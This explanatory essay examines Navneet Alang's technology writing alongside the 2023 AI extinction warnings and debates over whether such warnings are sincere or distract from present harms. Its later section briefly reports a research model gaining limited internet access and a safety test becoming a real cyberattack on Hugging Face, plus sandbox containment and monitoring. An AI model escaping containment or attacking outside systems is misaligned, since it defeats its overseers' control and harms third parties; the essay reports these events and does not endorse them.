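# Navneet Alang on AI existential risk and warnings of doom

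## Navneet Alang and the 2023 warnings about AI

Navneet Alang is a Toronto writer on technology and culture who has written about artificial intelligence in newspaper columns, magazine essays and a newsletter on technology and the good life. Some of that work dates from 2023, when leading scientists and the heads of several large AI companies signed public warnings that AI might end in catastrophe. The gravest warnings concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Other people worried more about present harms, such as misinformation, discrimination and the unlicensed use of creative work. Critics writing about AI for general readers that year disagreed sharply about what to make of the warnings.

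York University's undated alumni profile, *Navneet Alang*, lists a 2016 doctorate in English, bylines in The Atlantic, New York Magazine and the Globe and Mail, and writing on food and identity as well as technology. On the contributor page of the online magazine Hazlitt, *Navneet Alang*, the doctorate is "technically in English Literature, but was really just about Twitter". Alang has been the technology columnist at The Week, according to *Navneet Alang*, a biography on the Canadian rate-comparison site LowestRates.ca. By January 2023, Alang was also a freelance contributing technology columnist for the Toronto Star, and assessed ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released two months earlier, in *The fight over the future of AI* (Alang, 2023). The York profile also lists Alang as a team editor at the Star.

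None of this background is in machine learning, so a reader should not expect a forecast of when AI might become dangerous. A critic with this background is more likely to ask what people's hopes and fears about a machine show about the people. The title of an older Hazlitt piece, "The Crapple Maps App and What the Reaction Says About Us", raises the same question about a phone app.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

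Two documents did the most to bring existential risk into the news in 2023. The earlier one was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, according to Fortune (2023). The letter calls on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asks that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange the pause quickly.

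The institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's proposals for policymakers included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. Most AI research could continue, and products already on the market could stay there.

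"More powerful than GPT-4" is a vague boundary, as people pointed out. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, published on March 31, 2023, the Future of Life Institute suggested defining it by the total amount of computation in a training run, which it called a fair proxy for how powerful the resulting system is. A pause could then cover runs above some threshold. The institute answered the objection that rivals abroad would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, since biologists had already halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and used the meeting to agree on rules for resuming them.

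The letter's reasons, posed as four questions, are more mixed than its reputation suggests. The first two questions are about propaganda and untruth flooding the channels of information and about automating away jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The last two are about nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, although a permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above. The references include both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard source for fears about runaway AI, and the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of ever larger language models. Gebru, a computer scientist who had worked on AI ethics at Google, was nevertheless among those who dismissed the letter's concerns, according to The Logic's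 *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. The letter's page is dated March 22, but the news broke about a week later, when Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. That early count may not be accurate, because the letter leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters added false names. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Some of the genuine signatories expressed reservations, and the institute accepted that not all of them agreed with every part of it.

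The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, dated May 30, 2023, is a single sentence. Its signatories hold that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability or date, no explanation of how AI would kill everyone, and no instruction to any company or government.

The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, the center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared it. In the technical sense, a belief is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it, and know that the others know. A researcher who privately fears extinction but thinks this is a fringe opinion may keep quiet, but may speak up after seeing respected colleagues on a list of signatories. A short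 statement suits this purpose because it gives potential signatories less to disagree with.

Common Dreams' *Experts Urge Action to Mitigate 'Risk of Extinction From AI'* counted 80 AI scientists and more than 200 other notable figures among the statement's signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that people were already grappling with, so the statement's omission of present harms reflects its one-sentence format rather than the organisation's whole view.

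The pause letter requests a specific halt, while the extinction statement only ranks a risk. A lab that signed the letter and went on training a larger model would have publicly broken its word, but it is hard to think of anything a lab could do that would plainly break the extinction statement.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement, but Common Dreams reports that he had declined to sign the letter in March, after writing in February that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world". This is consistent with believing that the danger is extreme but that a six-month pause, which would have affected OpenAI first, is a poor remedy. It is also consistent with signing the statement because it was convenient and committed him to nothing.

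### Hinton's departure from Google

On May 1, 2023, between the two documents, Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the machine-learning techniques behind much of current AI, had left Google. Hinton explained on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how it impacts Google", not to criticize the company.

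Hinton told The New York Times that it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from using the technology for bad things. Hemmadi reports that he was also concerned about misinformation, employment, an arms race between companies and countries, and systems that were overtaking human intelligence in some fields. In March, Hinton told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked in the same interview about AI wiping out humanity, he answered that "it's not inconceivable". Four weeks after he left Google, his name was listed first on the extinction statement.

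This was local news in Toronto, though in most of the world it was a story about Google. Hinton had joined the University of Toronto's computer science department in 1987, and Google hired him in 2013 when it bought a startup he had spun out of the university. He was also chief scientific adviser to the city's Vector Institute, which was central to Canada's federal AI strategy. The city magazine, Toronto Life, profiled him in *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) as a man who feared that his life's work "could spell the end of humanity".

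Toronto also had a prominent doubter. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI developer Cohere, told The Logic he was nervous that the "real concerns" about deploying AI would get "washed out" by worries that owed more to science fiction. Alang, a technology columnist at the Toronto Star, could find both the warnings and criticism of them in the city.

### Sincere, symptom or distraction

Doom discourse is the public discussion of AI as a possible cause of human catastrophe. Its participants include people who respond to the warnings as well as those who issue them. A critic can take a warning in at least three ways.

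To take a warning as sincere is to suppose that the speaker believes it, and then to answer what the speaker said. Is the danger real? Would the remedy help? Sincerity does not make a warning true, and those who give one may admit as much. The Future of Life Institute worked on the assumption that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible, and sooner than many expected, and it added: "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Nor does a critic who takes the danger seriously have to put it first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) goes through the argument for extinction risk in some detail and grants that AI labs must eventually deal with it, yet gives priority to more immediate harms. (The ranking leans on a judgement that AI progress was slowing, which later systems have overturned.)

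A symptom reading interprets a warning as evidence about the culture that produces it, whether or not the warning is true. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot considers the warnings less of a concern for policy and more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Treating them as an expression of anxiety is a symptom reading, but the claim about policy goes further and needs its own argument, because an old fear can be about a real danger. Floods, for example, appear in the oldest myths and still happen.

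The distraction claim has two parts: talk of extinction draws attention, money or lawmakers' time away from present harms, and those harms deserve these resources more. The claim long predates the pause letter. *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times opinion piece published well before ChatGPT, complained that warnings by Musk, Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences while discrimination was finding its way into everyday algorithms.

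A warning can distract people without anyone intending it to, but people often conflate the claim that AI warnings are a distraction with a charge of bad faith. Common Dreams, for instance, raises the possibility that industry insiders signed the extinction statement to persuade officials that the industry could regulate itself, which would make their warning at least partly insincere.

The three readings are compatible because they concern different things: the speaker's belief, the culture around the speaker, and the effect on everyone else's attention. Suppose a scientist who sincerely fears extinction asks to address a parliamentary committee, and the committee gives the scientist the afternoon it had set aside for a hearing on biased hiring software. The warning is sincere, and it also displaces the hearing. If the members listened more readily because they grew up on films about murderous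 robots, the symptom reading is correct too.

This is why one common reply to the distraction claim falls short. The Future of Life Institute said it cared about discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and other harms, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute is right that both kinds of danger can be real and that the same people can care about both, but the two still compete for people's limited time.

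### Alang's writing beside the warnings

Alang was writing about AI well before 2023. His 2017 New Republic essay, *Turns Out Algorithms Are Racist*, is mostly about bias in software, with a passing remark on alarmism. Another of his essays starts from an exchange with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, according to a discussion of it in The Frailest Thing's *The Consolations of a Technologically Re-enchanted World*. In June 2023 Alang spoke in Toronto at an event on AI held by The Walrus, a Canadian magazine. The magazine published his "AI Is a False God" the next year, and Alang mentions in an appeal to donors on its site that the piece made the cover.

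| Date | Alang's writing and talks | Warnings | Text consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Essay on biased algorithms, The New Republic | | Full |
| January 28, 2023 | Column on ChatGPT and Google, Toronto Star | | Full |
| March 22, 2023 | | Pause letter | Full |
| May 1, 2023 | | News of Hinton's departure from Google | News report |
| May 30, 2023 | | Extinction statement | Full |
| June 28, 2023 | Talk on AI's "narrative of progress", The Walrus | | Organiser's summary |
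| November 2023 | Column, Toronto Star | | Opening lines |
| May 29, 2024 | "AI Is a False God", The Walrus | | Not available |

The January column appeared more than seven weeks before the pause letter, so it records what Alang thought of AI before the alarm. The June talk came four weeks after the extinction statement, but the organiser's summary does not mention extinction. This account of Alang's views does not draw on the text of "AI Is a False God", which was unavailable but may well contain Alang's fullest treatment of the subject.

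## What Alang's columns and newsletter say

Much of Alang's January 2023 Toronto Star column, "The fight over the future of AI", is practical. Google search once felt like magic, Alang wrote, but now often returns sludge and ads. A chatbot that answers in ordinary language could upend Google's search business, and Microsoft was reportedly investing $10 billion in OpenAI, partly to get the technology for itself.

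Alang granted that readers were right to be tired of "the next big thing", since so many earlier ones had come to nothing, but he thought AI might be the real one. He asked ChatGPT about the ills of English colonialism and found its several paragraphs on exploitation, prejudice and the extraction of wealth "remarkably complete". By his account, it could also write a reasonably competent essay on the history of Chinese restaurants in Canada, clean up the code of a simple app or produce a poem in the style of Shakespeare. ChatGPT put an answer together instead of pointing to places where one might be, as a search engine does. Alang expected office software to gain the same ability, so that a person could ask PowerPoint to turn notes into a presentation.

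### Underappreciated and overhyped

Alang's main judgement in the column is that ChatGPT may be both overhyped and underappreciated. It may be overhyped because, in Alang's view, it was "not even close to being truly intelligent", and underappreciated because of the effects it would have on search, office work and much else. These judgements are compatible because a machine can transform a trade without understanding it, as the power loom did.

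Alang defined AI as "the automation of some parts of human thinking", namely simple analysis, synthesis and aggregation. This is a modest claim, since it covers only some parts of thinking. But many office workers spend much of their day summarising and sorting information, which is why Alang called this automation a sea change for society as well as for tech.

Alang did not explain what true intelligence would require. It could mean conscious understanding, reliable reasoning, or the ability to form and pursue goals, and a system might have one of these without the others. The danger described in warnings of doom depends on what a system can do, so a very capable system could be dangerous while lacking whatever he had in mind. He was also judging the ChatGPT of January 2023, which was far weaker than the systems that followed it.

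The harms Alang listed are all present ones. He wrote that ChatGPT can give false information in an authoritative tone, that it had "massively complicated" the problem of misinformation, and that it raised questions of authorship and copyright. He attributed the errors to training on existing data, but that is only part of the explanation. A language model learns to produce likely text, so it can generate falsehoods even from accurate data. He also blamed Silicon Valley for once again releasing a technology with apparently no care for its effects. Without offering evidence of what anyone at OpenAI had thought, he said the people there either had not cared enough to consider authorship and copyright or had thought such matters beneath them.

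The column does not mention extinction or loss of control. Alang did not count lost jobs among the harms either, although he expected work to change "quite radically". The column predates the pause letter, so the omission shows only that a technology columnist could list the troubles with ChatGPT that winter without including existential risk.

Alang ended by saying that people would have to work out how to deploy the technology "to help rather than harm". This assumes that people will be the ones deploying it, but those who fear a loss of control worry that this could stop being true.

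Alang had mixed alarm and enthusiasm before. The Week's author page lists an earlier column of his, headlined "Technology did more good than harm this decade", with a summary that describes both the dangers and the possibilities as real.

### What "out of control" meant in 2019

In *Algorithms have gotten out of control. It's time to regulate them*, a column for The Week, Alang (2019) gave a fuller account of how software harms people. He wrote it just after McDonald's bought an AI company to analyse its customers' habits and sell them more food. He reasoned that if a hamburger chain was doing this, algorithms were everywhere. Large employers used them to sort job applicants, lenders to screen loans, and some authorities to predict which prisoners would reoffend.

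Alang argued that bias enters algorithms in two ways, though many people assumed that a computer would at least be impartial. The people who write an algorithm build their own flawed views into it, knowingly or not. The algorithm also draws on existing information, so it can repeat or worsen the prejudice already there. An institution that relies on such a system has in effect outsourced a decision, often to a process that the person affected does not understand. The prison case worried him most because a wrong prediction there could be devastating.

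His remedy was an "algorithm czar", a person or department in government whose only job would be to write and enforce rules for algorithms. He preferred this to regulating the big technology companies themselves, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and other politicians had suggested. The two approaches probably can't be separated so neatly. Alang noted that companies guard their formulas closely, and a regulator would need considerable power over the companies to inspect them.

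"Out of control" in that headline means that nobody was overseeing how businesses and public bodies used the software. Alang used similar words in another headline for The Week, "We're losing control of our computers", where he complained that people could no longer make their own devices do what they wanted. Neither column is about the loss of control that the pause letter raised, in which a machine escapes human direction. The remedies are more alike. The pause letter also called for new regulators, so a reader whom Alang had persuaded in 2019 could have supported that part of it without sharing the gravest worry in it.

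### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023 and had taken him back by the following Tuesday night. Alang brought up fears about AI safety in his Star column of November 25, *Cult of celebrity leads to tech chaos*. He described the field as roughly split between people who see AI as central to humanity's future, and so want it as fast as possible, and people who want to go carefully, often known as "doomers". Both camps, he wrote, assume that AI will one day think independently of its creators and far surpass human intelligence. He then told readers to forget for a moment whether any of this was "philosophically or technically sound". He was interested in the "almost religious split" between those who see AI as a saviour and those who see it as a potential devil.

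This sketch is serviceable for newspaper readers, but it misplaces some people. Altman belongs in both camps. He had signed the extinction statement in May, but in the New York Times reporting that Alang relied on, he wanted to move faster than his board. Caution also does not require the assumption about superhuman intelligence. The pause letter opened with concerns about propaganda and jobs, and a person could want to slow down for those reasons alone.

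Alang used the split to explain why OpenAI had a non-profit structure, which was "ostensibly" there to help it develop AI responsibly. The board wanted to go slowly, Altman did not, and the tension had been growing for some time. Alang cautioned that few details were available about exactly why Altman was fired. After the firing, employees revolted and powerful people in Silicon Valley pressed for a solution. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and later walked the claim back. Altman then returned as chief executive with a new board.

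Alang blamed the chaos itself on the cult of celebrity. He joked that, judging by the outrage, Altman alone would decide whether humanity ends up with robot assistants or scratching in the dirt for bugs. The joke is the column's only picture of catastrophe, and it is aimed at Altman's reputation. Alang pointed out that many people built the technology behind ChatGPT, often under senior specialists such as Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba. He saw famous tech leaders as figureheads who attract money and public attention for their stated aims. A company that ties itself to one of them is then exposed to that person's whims and careless remarks. His example was Elon Musk. He thought Musk's recent statements, some of which he called bigoted, had badly damaged the Twitter and Tesla brands.

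Alang wrote only about the danger to companies, but if he is right that so many people rallied to Altman because of his celebrity, then celebrity is a safety problem too. OpenAI's board was supposed to keep the development of AI responsible, yet when it fired Altman, its own chief executive, it could not keep him out for a week. Whatever the reason for the firing, a board that gives way in one dispute may well give way in another. Someone who feared existential risk would find that much more alarming than damage to a brand.

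Both of the year's famous warnings had appeared by then, but Alang mentioned neither. This is weak evidence about his views, since he was writing a short column about a boardroom fight and had little need to mention the warnings.

### The good life among machines

Alang's ideas about human meaning are easier to find in The Purposeful Object, a newsletter Alang described in several issues as about living the good life "amidst the miasma of the technomodern". Its 20 issues ran from October 2019 to January 2022. The last came out more than ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the newsletter shows Alang's earlier thinking about technology and living well, not a response to the warnings of 2023.

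The Purposeful Object's *TPO#1* (2019) opens with a bedroom door that would not stay open. Alang thought buying a doorstop would significantly improve his life, and this led him to an ideal he called purposefulness. It includes having a purpose in the large sense, as well as asking what the objects, art and pop culture in a life do and telling the useful from the merely alluring. He saw the danger that people who solve their problems by shopping will end up with a heap of plastic.

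In *TPO#15*, Alang (2020) defined the good life as one that has more pleasure and "feels more grounded and connected". He admitted that the term was vague, but it gives him a standard for judging technology and helps explain why efficiency alone never impresses him much. In a 2019 talk in Ottawa, which he recounted in The Purposeful Object's *TPO#4* (2019), he argued for seeking out moments when technology can deliver beauty "rather than just stuff".

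In the same issue, Alang wrote about an Ontario bakery that had brought out a sort of breadbox with slots for phones, which blocked their signals during dinner. He found it hilarious, but it had sold out, and he read that as a symptom of a widespread anxiety about how to get away from the world on our screens. He shared the anxiety enough to ask his readers how they coped.

Two of the issues have titles that might suggest an interest in the end of the world. In The Purposeful Object's *TPO#2* (2019), "What Wine Goes with the Apocalypse?", the apocalypse is climate change. Alang wrote that almost everyone he knew had some degree of climate despair, and that his own often took the form of wondering what might come after capitalism. AI appears only once, as part of a possible way out. Alang describes Cory Doctorow's novel *Walkaway*, in which decentralised AI, drones and 3-D printers let people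 leave mainstream society and live mostly independently. He did not know whether such a life was feasible or even desirable.

Issue 4, "Is it Enough?", comes closer to extinction, but only through the film *Bokeh*, in which a couple on holiday in Iceland wake up to find that everyone else has disappeared. Alang used this premise to ask whether one other person can ever be enough, when relationships normally sit among family, friends and the rest of the world. He took no interest in what might have caused the disappearance.

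In an October 2020 issue of his newsletter, Alang listed the pandemic, American decline, the teetering of liberal capitalism and the constant threat of climate change, and concluded that things were bad. He did not list AI. The issue does link to a piece about AI, an explanation of how handwriting recognition works on the iPad, which he called "super fascinating".

Alang had clearly felt dread himself, and he did not treat it as foolish. He was curious about what climate despair did to people, himself included, but he never hinted that the climate was fine. A critic could write about the fear of AI in the same way.

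### Machines that finish sentences

*Google wants to finish your sentences. That's a problem*, a column in The Week from around the end of 2019, connects machine learning to human expression. Google was bringing Smart Compose, which suggests the next few words as a person types, from its email service to its word processor. Alang admitted that he used the feature constantly and found it a little depressing because it was good. In routine emails, it tended to suggest exactly what he needed.

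His argument borrows from the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who described two opposing pressures on language. Centripetal forces, such as structures of power, pull it toward one standard form, while centrifugal forces, such as folk culture and marginalised voices, keep it varied. Alang placed algorithms on the centripetal side because machine learning takes what people have already written and suggests it back to them. Those who accept the suggestions produce more of the same, and the loop continues until everyone uses the same stock phrases, such as "circling back".

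Alang himself gave some of the evidence against this. The web is full of small communities with their own vocabularies, and the linguist Gretchen McCullough had just published a book on how inventive online language is. He conceded that one feature in one program was unlikely to change language fundamentally, and he had no measurements showing that it had begun to. His worry was about a tendency, which he thought people could either go along with or resist.

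In the same column he wrote that algorithms in writing software are not "going to doom us". The remark is about autocomplete, so it can't be taken as his view of existential risk. It does show the kind of loss he took seriously, in which people survive but sound more and more alike.

### "AI Is a False God" and the three readings

The title of Alang's 2024 cover story for The Walrus refers to a "false god," returning to the religious vocabulary of the Altman column. The phrase could mean that people are wrong to worship the machine or that they are wrong to fear it, and the title alone does not make clear which. In a donation appeal published by The Walrus, Alang called the essay the type of piece that only that magazine would have run, and said it offered context and complexity that "contemporary discussions" often lack. Such claims are to be expected in a fundraising appeal and do not indicate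 what the essay argues.

Of the three ways to take a warning, Alang's columns and newsletter best support treating it as a symptom. His phrase "almost religious" describes the culture around AI, and his whole complaint about celebrity is about that culture too. But he applied the phrase to the enthusiasts as much as to the doomers, and he deliberately left open whether either was right. It would be unfair to quote him as saying that fear of AI is only a displaced religious impulse.

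He also seems to have thought the doomers were sincere, since he described a clash of beliefs and accused nobody of pretending. He was suspicious of companies and their leaders. The word "ostensibly" and the idea that famous founders are there to attract capital could start an argument that some warnings are self-serving, but Alang did not make that argument.

The distraction claim has the least support, though readers might expect it given Alang's long interest in bias and misinformation. He described the harms and called for a regulator, but he did not weigh them against the danger of extinction in any of these columns or newsletter issues.

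Alang did not say in his columns or newsletter whether AI could cause human extinction, how likely that was, or whether the labs should have paused. He came closest to addressing these questions in a column that asked readers to forget "for a moment" whether the beliefs on either side were sound, but he did not return to that question in the column.

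## Are the warnings sincere, and do they distract from present harms?

In the spring of 2023, for an MIT course paper titled *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke directly to 21 signatories.

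Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read it all. But they all believed that AI development was moving too fast. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act.

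Only a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk. James Koppel, who works on software quality, worried about it most. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with the danger already present. Others feared misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, voice-cloning scams or the use of AI in war. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected to the engineering, pointing out that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it.

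About three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and someone who had signed for the publicity would be unlikely to admit it to an interviewer. Most of the people quoted are academics, so the interviews reveal little about the lab executives who signed the extinction statement two months later. But they do show that signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone expected extinction. They also complicate the claim that the warnings distract from present harms, because some of these people signed the letter to draw attention to those harms, even though it is famous for its talk of lost control.

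### Warnings as a sales tactic

Critics who call the warnings insincere are mainly talking about those from companies. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful, and makes itself look responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current systems can do. In her view, the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

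Issuing a warning takes little effort, so it helps to look at what companies give up. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after other work resumed, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. At the time, investors were reportedly disappointed with the company's growth, and its quarterly operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion.

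OpenAI halted training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes containing models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them.

The halts suggest that the warnings are not only a sales tactic, since a company that just wanted its models to seem powerful could have kept training them, but this evidence is not conclusive. Some of the internet users Liu quotes suspected marketing, and one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such an excuse from a real safety pause. The experts in BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, a Russian business report on the September halt, doubted that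 OpenAI was ready to give its competitors time and thought publicity might be a motive.

Legal and commercial concerns are another possible explanation. In July, one of OpenAI's safety tests had turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That gave the company reason to slow down, whatever it thinks about extinction.

OpenAI also held back a new model that September because of safety concerns. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see."

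Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, gave the sceptics better evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court.

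Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and found Anthropic's much weaker. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. A court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it unblocked. Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on company security and containment failures, but thought it read like business interests winning out over safety.

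Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. Anthropic did promise to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on November 30 warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself.

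A weak bill does not prove that the fear behind it is fake. People at a company can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that it is safer in their hands than under a government they distrust. That belief would be self-serving, but it could be sincere. The bill gives more reason to doubt a company's choice of remedy than its account of the danger.

### The case that extinction talk distracts

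A well-known version of the distraction claim adds that the diversion suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces this version to a 2023 Scientific American article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender.

An editorial in Nature that year added an argument about power. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial said this fear also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion to the exclusion of others. This is the strongest form of the claim that the warnings distract from present harms, because it can hold even if the public still cares about bias, as long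 as the people who set the agenda spend their time on something else.

Swoboda and colleagues examine each effect that the distraction argument attributes to warnings about existential risk, and find little support for them. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment than the warnings are. Technology executives were already influential before anyone asked them about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Public interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, held steady or grew.

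Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral source. Its evidence is also incomplete, because even if interest in AI ethics grew while the warnings were in the news, it might have grown more without them. Newsom's record is better evidence, since he had a bill on each kind of danger before him and chose the one on present harms.

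They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe, so an engineer assigned to one problem may make no progress on the other.

### Testing the claim with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the flattering results.

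One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

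The table gives the main effects of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for running many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
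| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
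| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or barely moved, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In February the headlines even made AI seem more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because a frightening story about a technology makes all its dangers easier to believe.

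The exception is the May result for impact. Participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Defenders of the distraction claim can fairly cite this result. But the June experiment found no such drop, and it was larger and had each participant rate every statement about immediate harm instead of just one. In June, every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

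The article's title, which flatly denies any distraction, is a little stronger than these results. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured people's answers after they read a handful of headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. The rating scales also let people score every danger a ten, so they did not have to choose between them.

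A regulator with six inspectors, however, has to choose what they inspect, and a foundation that gives its whole budget to research on runaway AI has nothing left for research on hiring software. So the public could remain just as worried about discrimination while the money and staff went elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, likewise takes the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Settling that would require tracking hearings, grants and staff time, and estimating what they would have been without the warnings.

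Warnings of extinction may not distract the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not mobilised people in a lasting way, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. If they are right, the warnings are most likely to distract the small number of officials, donors and researchers who take them seriously.

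### Fear that sounds like religion

A symptom reading often starts from the resemblance between talk of AI doom and religion. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess risk in public debate, cites critics in a 2023 Washington Post piece who thought claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The resemblance is easy to find. Struckman and Kupiec open their paper with Moloch, a god associated in the Hebrew Bible with child sacrifice, whom Allen Ginsberg turned into a monster of modern society in the poem "Howl". They use the name for the competitive pressure that drives companies to build AI faster than anyone thinks wise. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had blamed Moloch for the same thing in an interview.

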